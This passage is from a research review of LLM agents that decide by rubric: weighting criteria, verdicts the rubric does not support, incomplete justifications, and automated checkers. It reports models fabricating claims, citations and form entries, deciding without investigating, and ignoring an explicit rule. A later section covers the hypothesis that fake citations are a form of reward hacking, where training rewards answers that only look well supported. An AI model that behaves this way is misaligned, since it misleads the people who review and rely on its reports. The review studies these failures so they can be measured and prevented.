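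The researchers also asked whether the models' criteria resembled those of the students. For each of 75 questions, an LLM judge chose the closest match from three of the methods. For GPT-4o-mini, it chose the agent with three prompts 40 times, the team with written roles 22 times, and the single prompt 13 times, yet the single prompt was much more accurate than the other two. For Llama, the three-prompt agent matched best in 53 of 75 cases but answered only 43.3% of questions correctly. Han and colleagues suggest that this agent's broad lists of criteria made a match more likely. A reviewer who trusted the record with the most expert-looking criteria would often have trusted the less accurate method.

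Outside law, the results were mixed. Han and colleagues had two of the models re-rank the top ten universities in two published league tables. The procedure brought the models' rankings closer to the official order in two of the four comparisons and moved them further from it in the other two.

### Uncertain outcomes

A weighted sum treats each score as a known quantity. But a delivery score of 5 could mean that A is always slightly late, or that it is usually on time and occasionally delivers nothing. To handle cases like this, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, turned to expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user:

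U(a) = Σ_θ π(θ) · U(θ, a)

θ is a possible state of the world, such as a drought, and π(θ) is its probability.

The model first lists unknown factors that could affect the result, with a few plausible values for each. It rates how likely each value is in words, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the words into probabilities. The program then draws sample states and pairs them with the available actions. The model ranks small batches of these pairs, for example "plant pears, and demand falls" against "plant apples, and the harvest is poor". A statistical method turns the rankings into utilities. The program averages these for each action and picks the action with the highest average, without using the model for this calculation.

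Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two kinds of problem: which fruit a Californian farmer should plant, and which stock to buy for December 2023. Each had 120 versions, one for every combination of two or more out of seven fruits or seven stocks. GPT-4 with DeLLMa found the best fruit in 73.3% of cases and the best stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33.3% and 35.0% with a plain prompt. Picking at random would be right about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that with ordinary prompts, models tended to echo the mood of the source text without working through what might change.

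The 120 versions are much less evidence than 120 independent problems would be, because they all come from one ranking of seven fruits in one year. The stock problems all come from one month. A method that happened to favour the best fruit but was wrong about everything else would still get 63 of the 120 right.

In a follow-up test with fewer samples, GPT-4 scored 60.0% using its own forecasts and 58.3% when the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities for every value, a difference of two problems. The forecasts hardly affected GPT-4's score, though a reviewer auditing the record might think they were central to the decision. Most of the benefit probably came from making the model compare actions under specific circumstances. The forecasts made more difference for Claude 3, which scored 40.8% with them and 32.5% with equal probabilities.

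The utilities are also open to dispute. When Liu and colleagues judged pairs of outcomes themselves, they agreed with the models' preferences 65% to 70% of the time. They agreed with one another only 77.5% of the time, so some of their disagreement with the models reflects hard comparisons rather than bad models.

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves back towards a weighted sum. The model first extracts each option's attributes from a description of the situation. It then weights each attribute, drops those below a cutoff, adds up the rest, and writes an explanation of the winner. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, an attribute's weight can differ between options. In the purchasing example, price could have a weight of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The totals would then no longer reflect one trade-off applied to every option, and a reviewer would want a good reason for the difference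 in weights.

On the farming and stock problems, GPT-4o averaged 38.8% with a plain prompt and 70.7% with DecisionFlow. Structure had hurt small models in the legal test, but here Llama 3.1 8B improved from 50.0% to 72.4%. DeLLMa averaged about 65% with GPT-4, but its two versions averaged only 30.8% and 35.4% with GPT-4o, less than the plain prompt. A procedure that works with one model can evidently fail with its successor, so an operator who changes models should test it again.

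Chen and colleagues also used 200 medical triage cases in which the prompt told the model which value to follow, such as a high or low regard for fairness. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 88% of the cases that called for a high regard and 22% of those that called for a low one. With DecisionFlow, the figures were 90.5% and 68%. Writing out the attributes and weights seems to have helped the model apply priorities it wouldn't have chosen by default, which is what a buyer wants from a rubric. All three tests graded the final choice, not whether the explanations were true.

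Three people checked the individual steps in 80 cases and found scoring and filtering the least reliable. The models sometimes assigned poor values and sometimes filtered out information they needed. A record that lists only the surviving attributes would hide the filtering errors. In one reported case, the model calculated 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then declared the second one optimal, a contradiction that a reviewer could see from the numbers shown.

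### Weights from agents that play stakeholders

Some operators would rather have agents set the weights on behalf of the people affected. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* tested how reliable such weights are. In its simulated clinic, an intake agent, a provider agent and a scheduling agent used a scale of 1 to 9 to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. All three agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B.

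The agents' first answers looked reasonable. Ratings for overtime rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points when the experimenters described a clinic that was running late. In all 12 combinations of agent and clinic condition, the agent gave more relative weight to the criterion matching its role than the other two agents did.

Discussion undid much of this. After the agents had exchanged scores for three rounds, the average rise for overtime had fallen from 2.5 points to 1.0. The expected difference between roles was still clear in only 3 of the 12 combinations and had reversed in 6. When the agents exchanged arguments as well, the difference was clear in 1 combination and reversed in 3. In the later rounds, they cited another agent's argument in 96% of their turns. But when the experimenters had raised the waiting time, the agents mentioned it in only 9% of turns.

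Simple averaging moves each agent's scores part of the way towards the group's mean. It kept all 12 differences, as it had to, because it never changes the order of the scores. This suggests that an operator who wants a compromise would do better to average the first answers than to hold a debate, though the evidence comes from one small model.

The study also estimated revealed weights, which are inferred from choices rather than stated. Two larger Qwen models, with reasoning switched off, chose between paired plans for an emergency department. One plan in each pair had shorter waits, and the other needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. When the experimenters reversed the order of the plans, the 9-billion-parameter model changed its choice in at least 74% of pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in 39% to 71% of pairs, depending on the role it was playing. There was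 good evidence in only two of the six combinations of model and role that the plans' merits helped predict the choice after accounting for order.

To see whether this uncertainty mattered, the researchers compared using the average weights with a more cautious method, which took the option whose worst total across the range of plausible weights was least bad. The methods led to different choices for 10 of 16 clinic schedules and 5 of 6 emergency plans. In one case, the average weights led to a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting and 6 of overtime, while the cautious method led to 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime. The study involved no real patients or staff, so it can't show which schedule they would prefer.

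### When the rubric leaves the winner open

A rubric without weights allows any value for w(delivery), so A's lead of 2 − 6·w(delivery) can be anything from nearly 2 to nearly −4. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* counts a verdict as supported only if the same option wins under every weighting the rubric permits. The paper uses the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner without that support and without declaring the extra assumption. The term describes only the verdict, not what the model was thinking.

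With this test, buyers don't need to settle on exact weights. If a buyer declares only that delivery's weight is between 0.2 and 0.3, A's lead is between 0.2 and 0.8, so A wins at any weight in that range. If the range is 0.3 to 0.4, it includes one third, so the winner is still undecided.

To find out what models do in open cases, the researchers built 4,200 pairs of answers to simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity, and use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer passes at least one criterion that the other fails.

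In the main experiment, the models received a list stating, for each criterion, which answer was better or that the two were equal, so they didn't have to read the answers. Their instructions were to name an answer the winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to return "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted. The instructions explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority votes.

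Six open models, run without reasoning, correctly handled all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 exact ties. On the conflicts, Mistral-Small-24B still named a winner in 9% of pairs and GLM-4-9B in 81%. The six models made 2,233 of these unsupported picks in total.

The researchers then swapped the labels of the two answers and asked again. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer both times, and it was always the answer that won on more criteria. The models had been following the majority rule that the prompt prohibited. The 577 cases cover 282 different pairs, because several models could make the same pick. The other picks depended on position. In 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first.

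A majority vote across criteria ignores the size of each lead, so it isn't a neutral way to break a deadlock. Between the suppliers, it would choose A, which is ahead on two of the three criteria. But if the buyer weights the criteria equally and adds up the scores, A and B tie at 7.33, because B's lead on delivery is twice the size of either of A's leads.

With reasoning switched on, three open models made only 2 unsupported picks in 9,720 judgments in this setting. Prompts this strict are rare, though. When asked which answer was better overall, with a tie allowed, the six original models named a winner in 96.6% to 100% of 849 conflicts. Naming a winner broke no instruction in this prompt, but many people would phrase the request this way.

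GPT-6.1-sol, a recent and much stronger model, shows the same split. It read the full answers in 400 conflicting presentations and never named a winner when it had the explicit rule. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, it named a winner in 176 cases, and in 119 of these it gave no premise that would justify the choice. Its own marks on the criteria showed the conflict every time. In 52 of those 119 responses, a reviewer would find only the conflicting marks and a winner. The other 67 contained more text, but none of it supplied the missing premise.

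A model can also obey the rule and still reach an unsupported result if its scores are inaccurate. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also say which is better overall. They selected 23 pairs in which all four people saw the same conflict between criteria, and showed each pair to the model in both orders. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. It had applied the rule correctly to its own scores every time, but in those 16 responses the scores didn't show the conflict that the people saw.

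The last MultiPref analysis uses no model. The researchers applied the rule to each person's own scores and compared the result with that person's overall verdict. The two disagreed in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When the researchers replaced the person's scores with the average of the other three people's, disagreements rose to 780 (28.8%). Using just one other person's scores had a similar effect. The rule and the cases stayed the same, so the whole increase comes from using other people's scores. A purchasing agent could likewise apply a buyer's weights correctly and still order from a supplier the buyer would have rejected, because the agent and the buyer would score the offers differently.

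### Declared weights, open verdicts and code

One remedy is to declare the missing trade-off, as an exact weighting or a range. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* measures the effect on HUMAINE, a large collection of human comparisons of chatbots on four criteria. With no weights, the rule could decide 78.0% of 30,425 cases. Declaring that every criterion counts for between 20% and 40% raised this to 80.5%. The result contradicted the person's overall verdict in 3.9% of the newly decided cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases that needed no weights. The paper also tests inferring each person's range from up to four of their earlier choices. The extra decisions this allowed were wrong 15.1% of the time.

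These drawbacks are minor for a choice between chatbots, and a buyer may well accept them. Auditors can now find the assumption in the record, along with the name of the person responsible for it. But a declared weight can still be a bad one, and weights alone can't express a veto.

An operator can also let the agent return "undetermined". This needs an explicit rule and preferably a reasoning model, since the six open models often ignored the option. Someone also has to resolve the cases the agent returns. The safeguard depends on the scores too. If the agent generously raises A's delivery score from 5 to 9, A is at least as good as B on every criterion, and the agent has no reason to return "undetermined".

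Finally, a program can do the arithmetic, as it does in DeLLMa. It will always pick 1.26 over 1.17, and a reviewer who runs it again will get the same result. It can also calculate the winner across a range of weights and report no winner if the result changes within that range. However, it can't check whether the scores it receives are true.

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, also let code do the scoring. A language model translates each written criterion into a Python function once, and the functions then grade every answer without a model. Code can express rules that a plain weighted sum can't. For instance, if a patient is allergic to penicillin, a function can reward recommendations of other antibiotics and penalize a recommendation of amoxicillin. However, all criteria had equal weight in the experiments, so the results provide no evidence about how to choose weights.

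The task was to pick the better of two responses from HealthBench, ArgQuality (arguments) or HelpSteer (general assistance). Three models each wrote three sets of functions, some with access to text-analysis tools. The baseline was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that applied the criteria as written.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
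| Written rubric, Qwen judge | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of nine sets of functions | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| Worst of nine sets of functions | 40% | 67% | 58% |

The best functions beat the written rubric on all three collections, and the fastest set took 0.009 seconds per case, compared with 1.7 for the judge. But Dhole and colleagues picked the best set separately for each collection, after seeing the results. On HealthBench, only one of the nine sets did better than the written rubric. The models that wrote the functions were also stronger than the model that judged the written criteria, which may explain part of the improvement. On medical conversations, GPT-5.5 did much better with no rubric, probably because words and structure reveal less about whether medical advice is sound.

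One generated function declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts add up to only 19, so no answer could get full marks. Anyone who reads the code can find and fix this mistake, which is hardly possible when a model makes the same mistake without writing out its scoring. Dhole and colleagues didn't test how easily people can read these programs, and the more elaborate ones may be hard to follow.

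They also warn that visible scoring rules invite gaming. If a purchasing agent's security function looks for the phrase "certified data protection", suppliers will soon put that phrase in every offer, whether or not they have a certificate. Code that only adds up scores doesn't have this weakness. For a purchase like the one above, a few lines of code can store the weights and the scaling, apply any minimum scores and compute the totals, while the agent or a person still reads the offers.

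## Whether explicit structure reduces unsupported justifications

A program can add up the purchasing agent's scores correctly and still pick A because of a certificate that nobody has. A rubric might prevent this by requiring the agent to justify each score separately. For every criterion, the agent has to name the rule it applied and the evidence that meets the rule, then give its judgment.

If a security score of 9 requires a current certificate, the agent would cite the document number and the passage that mentions the certificate as evidence. If there is no such passage, the accurate entry is "not established", and the agent can't award the 9.

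Agents may not fill in such entries honestly. The largest controlled test of this kind of requirement measured omitted reasons rather than invented ones.

### Decisions under written rules

Zhao and colleagues built RGDT-Bench, the test in which 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete grounds. It covers four kinds of decision. Policy questions include whether someone can reclaim value added tax on a computer. Contract questions concern whether a clause supports a given statement, and regulation questions concern whether a person meets the conditions for a benefit. Transaction questions concern whether a basketball deal complies with the National Basketball Association's collective bargaining agreement.

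There are 452 cases. For contracts and transactions, the researchers also made versions with misleading extra passages and versions with longer documents, for a total of 904 prompts. Six open models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families each answered every prompt 16 times, producing 86,784 responses.

GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the claims from each model's written reasoning without seeing the reference answers. A program then compared the claims and the final answer with the reference on five points:

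- **Rule use:** each judgment rests on the rule that governs it.
- **Condition:** the response judges every required condition correctly, including any that the evidence leaves open.
- **Evidence:** the supplied material supports each judgment.
- **Aggregation:** the response combines all the required conditions in the way the rules prescribe.
- **Outcome:** the final answer is right.

A justification is complete only if it passes all five. The main measure is the gap among correct answers:

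gap = correct answers with incomplete grounds / correct answers the program could grade

Zhao and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which two responses correctly reject a claim. One rejects it for a missed deadline, although the claimant has a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. A check of the outcome alone would pass both responses, even though the first gives the claimant a false reason.

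The gap ranged from 24.8% for the larger Qwen model to 76.7% for the smaller DeepSeek model. In each family, the larger model did better. Of the incomplete justifications, 44.5% had faults in rule use, 41.6% in aggregation, 33.9% in evidence and 32.3% in conditions. These add up to more than 100% because many responses had several faults.

Three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 87.08% of them. Agreement was 97.78% on contracts but 79.44% on basketball transactions. Replacing the automatic labels with the human ones changed the gap for each kind of decision by less than two points, so the automatic grading doesn't seem to have caused the gap.

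When models received longer excerpts instead of just the relevant passages, the share of complete justifications fell by 6.67 points on average. Adding a few misleading passages made little difference. An agent that gathers its own documents will usually have something closer to the longer excerpts, with the relevant clause somewhere in the middle of a file.

### What asking for structure changed

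The controlled comparison used three instructions. The original told models to cite the identifier of any rule or evidence they relied on, but didn't ask them to cover everything. The second required them to assess every condition and every applicable rule, give the evidence for and against each, and explain how the judgments combined, in ordinary prose. The third asked for the same content in a form with five blank fields: rule or condition, evidence, judgment and exceptions, contribution to the decision, and final aggregation.

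Each of the six models answered 180 test prompts four times under each instruction, for a total of 12,960 responses. The documents and settings were the same throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with incomplete grounds.

| Model | Original instruction | Full coverage in prose | Full coverage in fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.5 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
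| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 38.6 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 29.6 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.3 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.5 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Mean | 40.1 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

The prose version reduced the average gap from 40.08% to 38.09%, and the form reduced it to 38.81%. This means one or two more of every 100 correct answers had complete grounds, while 38 or 39 still didn't.

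Even these reductions may be partly noise. Zhao and colleagues found no significant changes in accuracy after correcting for eighteen comparisons, but they report no significance test for the gap. Each version reduced the gap for five of the six models. If each model were equally likely to improve or worsen by chance, at least five would improve about 11% of the time.

On average, the form's fields added no benefit over prose. Both required the same content, so the difference between them isolates the effect of layout. The gap was 0.72 points larger with the form, and four of the six models did better with prose. Accuracy was about a point higher with the form. Both differences are too small to rely on.

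This result is discouraging if we expect templates to make models thorough, but it may not apply to every rubric. The original instruction already asked for citations, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of citations. The form was also blank, so models had to work out for themselves which conditions applied, and a model that overlooks an exception when writing prose will probably overlook it when filling in a form. The purchasing agent's rubric, by contrast, lists price, delivery and security in advance, which at least makes it obvious when one is missing.

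Nothing enforced the form, either. The instruction applied to the model's reasoning before its final answer, and the program graded whatever the model wrote there. Some models may have ignored the fields, so the result shows only the effect of asking for structure. A system that rejects answers with missing fields could do better, but it would also put more pressure on the model to write something in each one.

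### Incomplete reasons and invented ones

The 40.2% is not a rate of hallucination, because a justification can fail for an omission alone. In one published example, a contract case with three conditions, the model judged all three correctly and correctly noted that a contradiction on one was enough for a negative answer. It failed because its final step didn't mention the other two. A purchasing agent would fail in the same way if it correctly rejected a supplier for missing a mandatory security standard but didn't explain how price and delivery entered the decision.

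Other failures are much closer to invention. In a basketball case, the rules depended on a team's total salary, which the documents didn't give. The model wrote "we can assume Team A's team salary is less than cap" and wrongly approved the deal. In a regulation case, a benefit depended on whether a soldier had received treatment and was likely to be discharged for a disability. The documents said only that he had served in the army and lost a leg, but the model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged."

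The model's final answer in that case was "insufficient evidence", which was correct because the documents didn't mention treatment. The model was able to abstain on the decision as a whole, but it still guessed about one of the conditions. A rubric that offers "undetermined" only as a final verdict has the same weakness, and offering it for each criterion would be better.

Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the incomplete justifications contain something made up. The evidence check is the closest measure, but a response can fail it either by omitting evidence or by making a claim the documents don't support. The models also received all the documents in one prompt and used no tools.

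### How well graders spot the gaps

An operator might accept incomplete justifications if a grader could find them later. Zhao and colleagues tested fifteen LLM judges and three existing reward models (models trained to score answers). The judges received the task, the response and a detailed rubric covering all five checks, but did not receive the reference.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen complete justification a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting a tie as half. AUROC is 100% for a perfect grader and 50% for random guessing.

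The best of the eighteen graders scored 57.26% when all the answers were correct. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model than any that wrote the responses, scored 55.99% in that case and 70.54% when the set included wrong answers, which automatically count as incomplete. The graders seem to have been much better at detecting wrong conclusions than missing reasons.

A judge also needs a cutoff score below which it flags a justification. With cutoffs chosen on separate data, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged only about 9% of the incomplete justifications among correct answers. Three judges gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.90 that the reasoning about the soldier was complete.

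A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the completeness labels reached an AUROC of 69.24%, compared with 58.87% when it was trained only on whether answers were right. With a cutoff applied to its scores, the model trained on completeness correctly passed 84.16% of the complete justifications but caught only 33.56% of the incomplete ones.

The scorer also helped somewhat in choosing among several attempts. When it picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, 60.70% of its picks were correct and complete, against 51.01% for a random pick. Most of that improvement came from picking more correct answers. Among the correct picks, the share that were also complete rose only from about 70% to about 74%. The scorer trained on right answers did nearly as well, at 59.47%, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two scorers includes zero.

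These graders judged text against documents they were given. An agent's reasons often concern something it did or looked up, and the errors in them are more varied.

### Agents that search for their own evidence

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen legal agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The agents could search for statutes and cases, and most could also look up exact articles and search the web. An LLM judge checked each complete run, including the tool calls, for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen concern the law and the facts of the case, and the other eight concern how the agent worked.

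A rule-and-evidence entry for each criterion would expose some of these errors more easily than others:

| Error | Example | Would the entry expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Citing Article 1300 of a code with 1,260 articles | Yes, as soon as someone looks it up |
| Misapplied source | Citing an article on marital property as a rule about marital debts | Only if someone reads the article |
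| Invented fact | Stating that a couple divorced by agreement when the case doesn't mention it | Yes, if the entry must quote a passage |
| Omitted exception | Analysing a contract without considering whether it is unconscionable | Only if the rubric lists the exception |
| Misread tool result | Reading a case date of 2018 as 2008 | Only if the reviewer opens the result |
| Early conclusion | Choosing a criminal charge first, then citing only statutes that fit it | Probably not, since every entry can be accurate |

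Depending on the agent, 89.0% to 98.7% of runs contained at least one error. Among runs that answered the closed questions correctly, an average of 68% contained a legal or factual error and 37% contained a procedural error, meaning an error in how the agent worked. The rate of legal or factual errors was above 60% for every agent, while the rate of procedural errors ranged from 7% to 85%.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary law office should expect. Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six models had all failed it in four attempts each. On questions this hard, more of an agent's right answers may be lucky, which would raise the share of right answers with wrong reasons. The headline rates also combine invented sources with much milder faults, such as citing the wrong paragraph of the right article.

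The study ran five models in three frameworks with the same legal tools, which amounts to an informal test of structure. ReAct is the standard think-then-act prompt, Plan-and-Execute makes the agent write a plan first, and LawThinker adds a stage in which the agent verifies the law it has found. For four of the five models, ReAct had the lowest share of runs with an error or tied for the lowest. The differences were at most about four percentage points, and longer runs have more room for errors, so this isn't strong evidence against planning or verification.

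The results for errors in how the agent worked depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.4, LawThinker cut the share of runs containing such an error from 60.1% under ReAct to 46.2%. With Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share from 82.3% to 93.1%. Results also varied by model when models used the Analytic Hierarchy Process to answer legal questions, and only GPT-4o-mini improved. None of the three frameworks is a decision rubric, but a weak model may find a rubric just as hard to follow.

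### Citing pages the agent never opened

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specific failure, in which an agent decides without investigating. In its 750 tasks, an agent reviews shop refunds, moderates a forum or checks edits to Wikipedia. The visible information often points to the wrong decision, and the agent has to open other pages to find out why. In one task, a customer has returned half of their 30 orders, which looks like fraud, but the order history shows that every return was an exchange for another size.

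The researchers ran eight models on 115 of the tasks. A program extracted specific claims, such as quantities, names and web addresses, from each agent's reasoning and compared them with the known facts and the pages the agent had visited. Claims found in neither counted as fabricated. The two subtypes of fabricated claims were web addresses the agent had never visited and invented details such as dates and numbers.

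Across 2,424 runs, 12.6% contained a fabricated claim. Without hints, the rates by model and type of site ranged from 6.0% to 32.2%, and 21 of the 24 were above 12.6%. GPT-5.1 fabricated something in 32.0% of the shop cases. The overall figure covers more runs than these 24 rates do, so lower rates in the other runs may account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The program matched text literally, so it could flag supported claims and miss fabricated ones. If an agent counted 14 orders on a page and wrote "14 orders", the program might flag this as fabricated because the number didn't appear on the page. The program would miss an invented motive, which contains no quantity, name or address to extract.

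Fabrication was only part of the problem. When forum decisions depended on a user's history, agents decided correctly in 70.8% of cases but scored 5.0% for reasoning quality. Sakib and colleagues conclude that in these cases the agents were mostly relying on surface impressions rather than inventing evidence. If such an agent has to fill in an evidence field, the only true thing it can write is that it didn't look at the evidence.

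Hints about where to look, such as "by checking the referenced user's actual comments", led agents to visit more of the necessary pages, by 16.0 percentage points for the shop, 9.0 for the forum and 3.2 for Wikipedia. Decision accuracy rose by 11.4 points for the shop and 7.9 for the forum. It did not rise for Wikipedia, where five of the eight models became less accurate.

These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers took the better result from two kinds of hint for each model and site, and wrote the hints using keywords from the correct solution. The comparison also covers investigation, reasoning and decisions, not fabricated claims. Still, it suggests that an agent gets no help from a rubric that reads "Evidence:" followed by a blank, but can act on one that reads "Open the order history and state the reason for each return." A shop that handles hundreds of refunds a week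 could write that instruction without knowing the correct decision for any of them.

### When a form demands an answer

Required fields could make invented justifications more common. Asking Rastogi's models for a reason produced more reasons but did not make them more accurate, and a form requires a reason for every criterion, even when there is nothing to report.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested this with questions that the material did not answer. Models replied in free prose, in a JSON form with a value for "no evidence", or in a JSON form with required fields and no such value.

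When a form had required fields and no option to abstain, nine open models and GPT-5.5 each invented an entry in 100% of trials. The form's design partly explains this figure, since a model could avoid inventing an entry only by breaking the format. Operators often use such forms anyway because the program that receives the agent's output expects a value in every field.

Even with a "no evidence" value available, the nine open models (0.8 to 26 billion parameters) invented entries in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. The option made a real difference only for models that rarely invented entries anyway. A written instruction was no more reliable, as it had no effect on four of the six models tested with required fields.

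*PhantomFill* identifies fields with a fixed list of values and no option to decline as the most dangerous. The purchasing agent's security score, a whole number from 0 to 10, is one of these. An agent with no information about A's security has to pick a number, and even a cautious 5 looks like a finding to later readers. Adding "not established" to the scale is easy, but many models evidently ignore such an option, so an operator should test it on cases with missing evidence before relying on it.

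Some forms require the model to make up an answer when it lacks the information. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model can't fill. The model enters a row of hash signs in a text field, which is an obvious placeholder, but in a field with a fixed list it enters the form's default or, if there is none, the first permitted value. If the purchasing agent followed these rules and its certificate field allowed "valid", "expired" and "none" in that order, with no default, it would record a missing certificate as valid.

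A valid form is also weak evidence that its contents are true. On *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of individual values wrong. These errors had many causes, not only invention. An operator who monitors only how often the agent returns a valid form would miss almost all of them.

The wording inside the form can matter too. Designers usually attach a short description to each field, and *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) found that some models follow these descriptions even when they conflict with the main prompt. If the prompt tells the purchasing agent to report missing evidence but the field description reads "the certificate that justifies the score", some models may follow the description and supply a certificate. Repeating the rule about missing evidence in the description seems sensible,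 although the experiment didn't test that remedy.

### Demanding a citation

Mandatory citations carry a similar risk. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations that ten commercial models produced when asked for academic references. In 3,030 control responses without such a request, the models gave no formal citations, so all the fabricated references followed an explicit request to cite.

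The paper concludes that asking models for citations induces them to invent some. That is true in a narrow sense, because a model that cites nothing can't invent a citation. But the uncited answers may have contained just as many false statements, in a form that is harder to check. A request for citations can turn a vague unsupported claim into a specific false one, which a reviewer may well prefer.

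Invented citations are also easier to detect when a model must cite from a fixed list. In the academic study, models could cite anything in the scholarly literature. Zhao and colleagues' models had a short list of numbered rules and evidence items, so a program could instantly detect a citation to an item that wasn't on the list. A similar check would work for the purchasing agent if it may cite only documents in its own file. The agent could still cite a real document that doesn't support the score, and someone would have to read the document to notice.

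Several independent runs also reveal more about a citation's reliability than a single run. In the academic study, citation accuracy rose from 28.6% to 88.9% when the same model produced the same reference in repeated runs. An operator could run the purchasing agent several times and distrust any evidence that appears only once, though this would not catch errors the model makes consistently.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hypothesizes that models fabricate citations because training may reward answers for looking well supported. Developers train models on judgments of which answers are better. Checking citations takes a lot of work, and an evaluator who doesn't check can't tell a fabricated citation from a real one. The paper tests the hypothesis by comparing versions of the same model at successive stages of training.

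If the hypothesis is right, evidence fields could have a similar effect on agents trained with rubric scores. If a judge gives a point for each criterion that has a source beside it, but doesn't open the sources, an agent that always enters a source will score higher than one that sometimes enters "not established". Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive to guess on exam questions, where points are given for answers rather than evidence.

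### Counting invented reasons with and without a rubric

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor *PhantomFill* compared how often the same agent invents reasons for ordinary choices when it uses a rubric and when it writes free prose. Zhao and colleagues ran a comparison suited to testing a decision rubric, but they measured completeness. The invention measured in *PhantomFill* was in response to questions that had no answer.

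Some of the data needed to answer this may already exist. The program that processed Zhao and colleagues' responses has a field for citations that don't match the supplied material. Counting these separately for each of the three instructions would show whether the form led models to cite material that wasn't there. The counts would miss cases where a model misdescribes a real document, but the evidence check could likewise be split into reasons that lack support and reasons that the documents contradict.

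The share of reasons that are false and the share of decisions containing a false one can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent writing prose gives three reasons for each purchase, and 8% of its reasons are unsupported. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsupported reason in a purchase is

1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%

Now suppose a rubric with ten criteria makes the agent more careful, so that only 5% of its reasons are unsupported. The chance becomes

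1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Each reason is more reliable, yet nearly twice as many purchases contain a false one. The true figures would probably be lower because errors aren't independent; Zhou and colleagues found that several kinds tend to occur together. Even so, more purchases can contain a false reason when each reason is more reliable, and a buyer who adds criteria to make a rubric more thorough can expect more entries that need checking.

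## Checking an agent's work against a rubric

A rubric with ten criteria produces ten entries to check for every purchase. Few buyers would read them all, so operators often have a second model do the checking. This model applies a rubric to a message from the agent or to the log of a finished run. The system then passes the work on, returns it to the agent for revision, or withholds it.

*MASRubric* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker with all three outcomes for teams of agents that solve maths and programming problems. In such a team, each agent's message normally goes straight to the agents after it, which build on any mistake it contains.

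### Criteria from past failures

MASRubric's criteria describe mistakes rather than good answers. Each has a name, a description of the misconception behind the mistake, a condition for when the criterion applies, and an instruction on what to check.

Wang and colleagues collected the criteria by running a team of agents on about 4,000 maths problems with known answers. When the final answer was wrong, GPT-5.4 examined each agent's message and wrote criteria for the mistakes it found. It could write none, since an agent may do its part correctly in a run that fails. Another model compared each new criterion with the 20 most similar ones already in the bank and rejected duplicates. This left 2,000 criteria for maths, and the same procedure produced 2,545 for programming.

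The checker needs correct answers only at this stage, so it can later work on problems without supplied answers. But a bank built this way covers only failures that someone noticed. If a purchasing department never found out that a certificate was invented, its past orders would yield no criterion about invented certificates.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a research agent sends the purchasing agent a message recommending supplier A. The checker first describes the situation in a few keywords, such as "comparing suppliers" and "citing a certificate". A program finds the 20 criteria whose conditions are closest in meaning to these keywords, and the checker keeps up to five that apply. It then examines the message once for each criterion and records a violation (v = 1) or none (v = 0), with a reason. With K criteria, the share satisfied is

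p = 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

For maths, a message passes if p is at least 60%. Here is how an invented example might go:

| Possible mistake | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a document that is not in the file | Violated | Violated |
| Compares prices in different currencies | Violated | Satisfied |
| Treats an estimated delivery date as guaranteed | Violated | Satisfied |
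| Leaves out a supplier that made an offer | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Copies a figure incorrectly | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Share satisfied | 40% | 80% |
| Outcome | Revise | Pass |

The checker returns the first version with its three reasons. The agent corrects the currencies and the delivery date but still cites the missing certificate, and the message passes. If the share had stayed below 60% after three revisions, the checker would have withheld the message.

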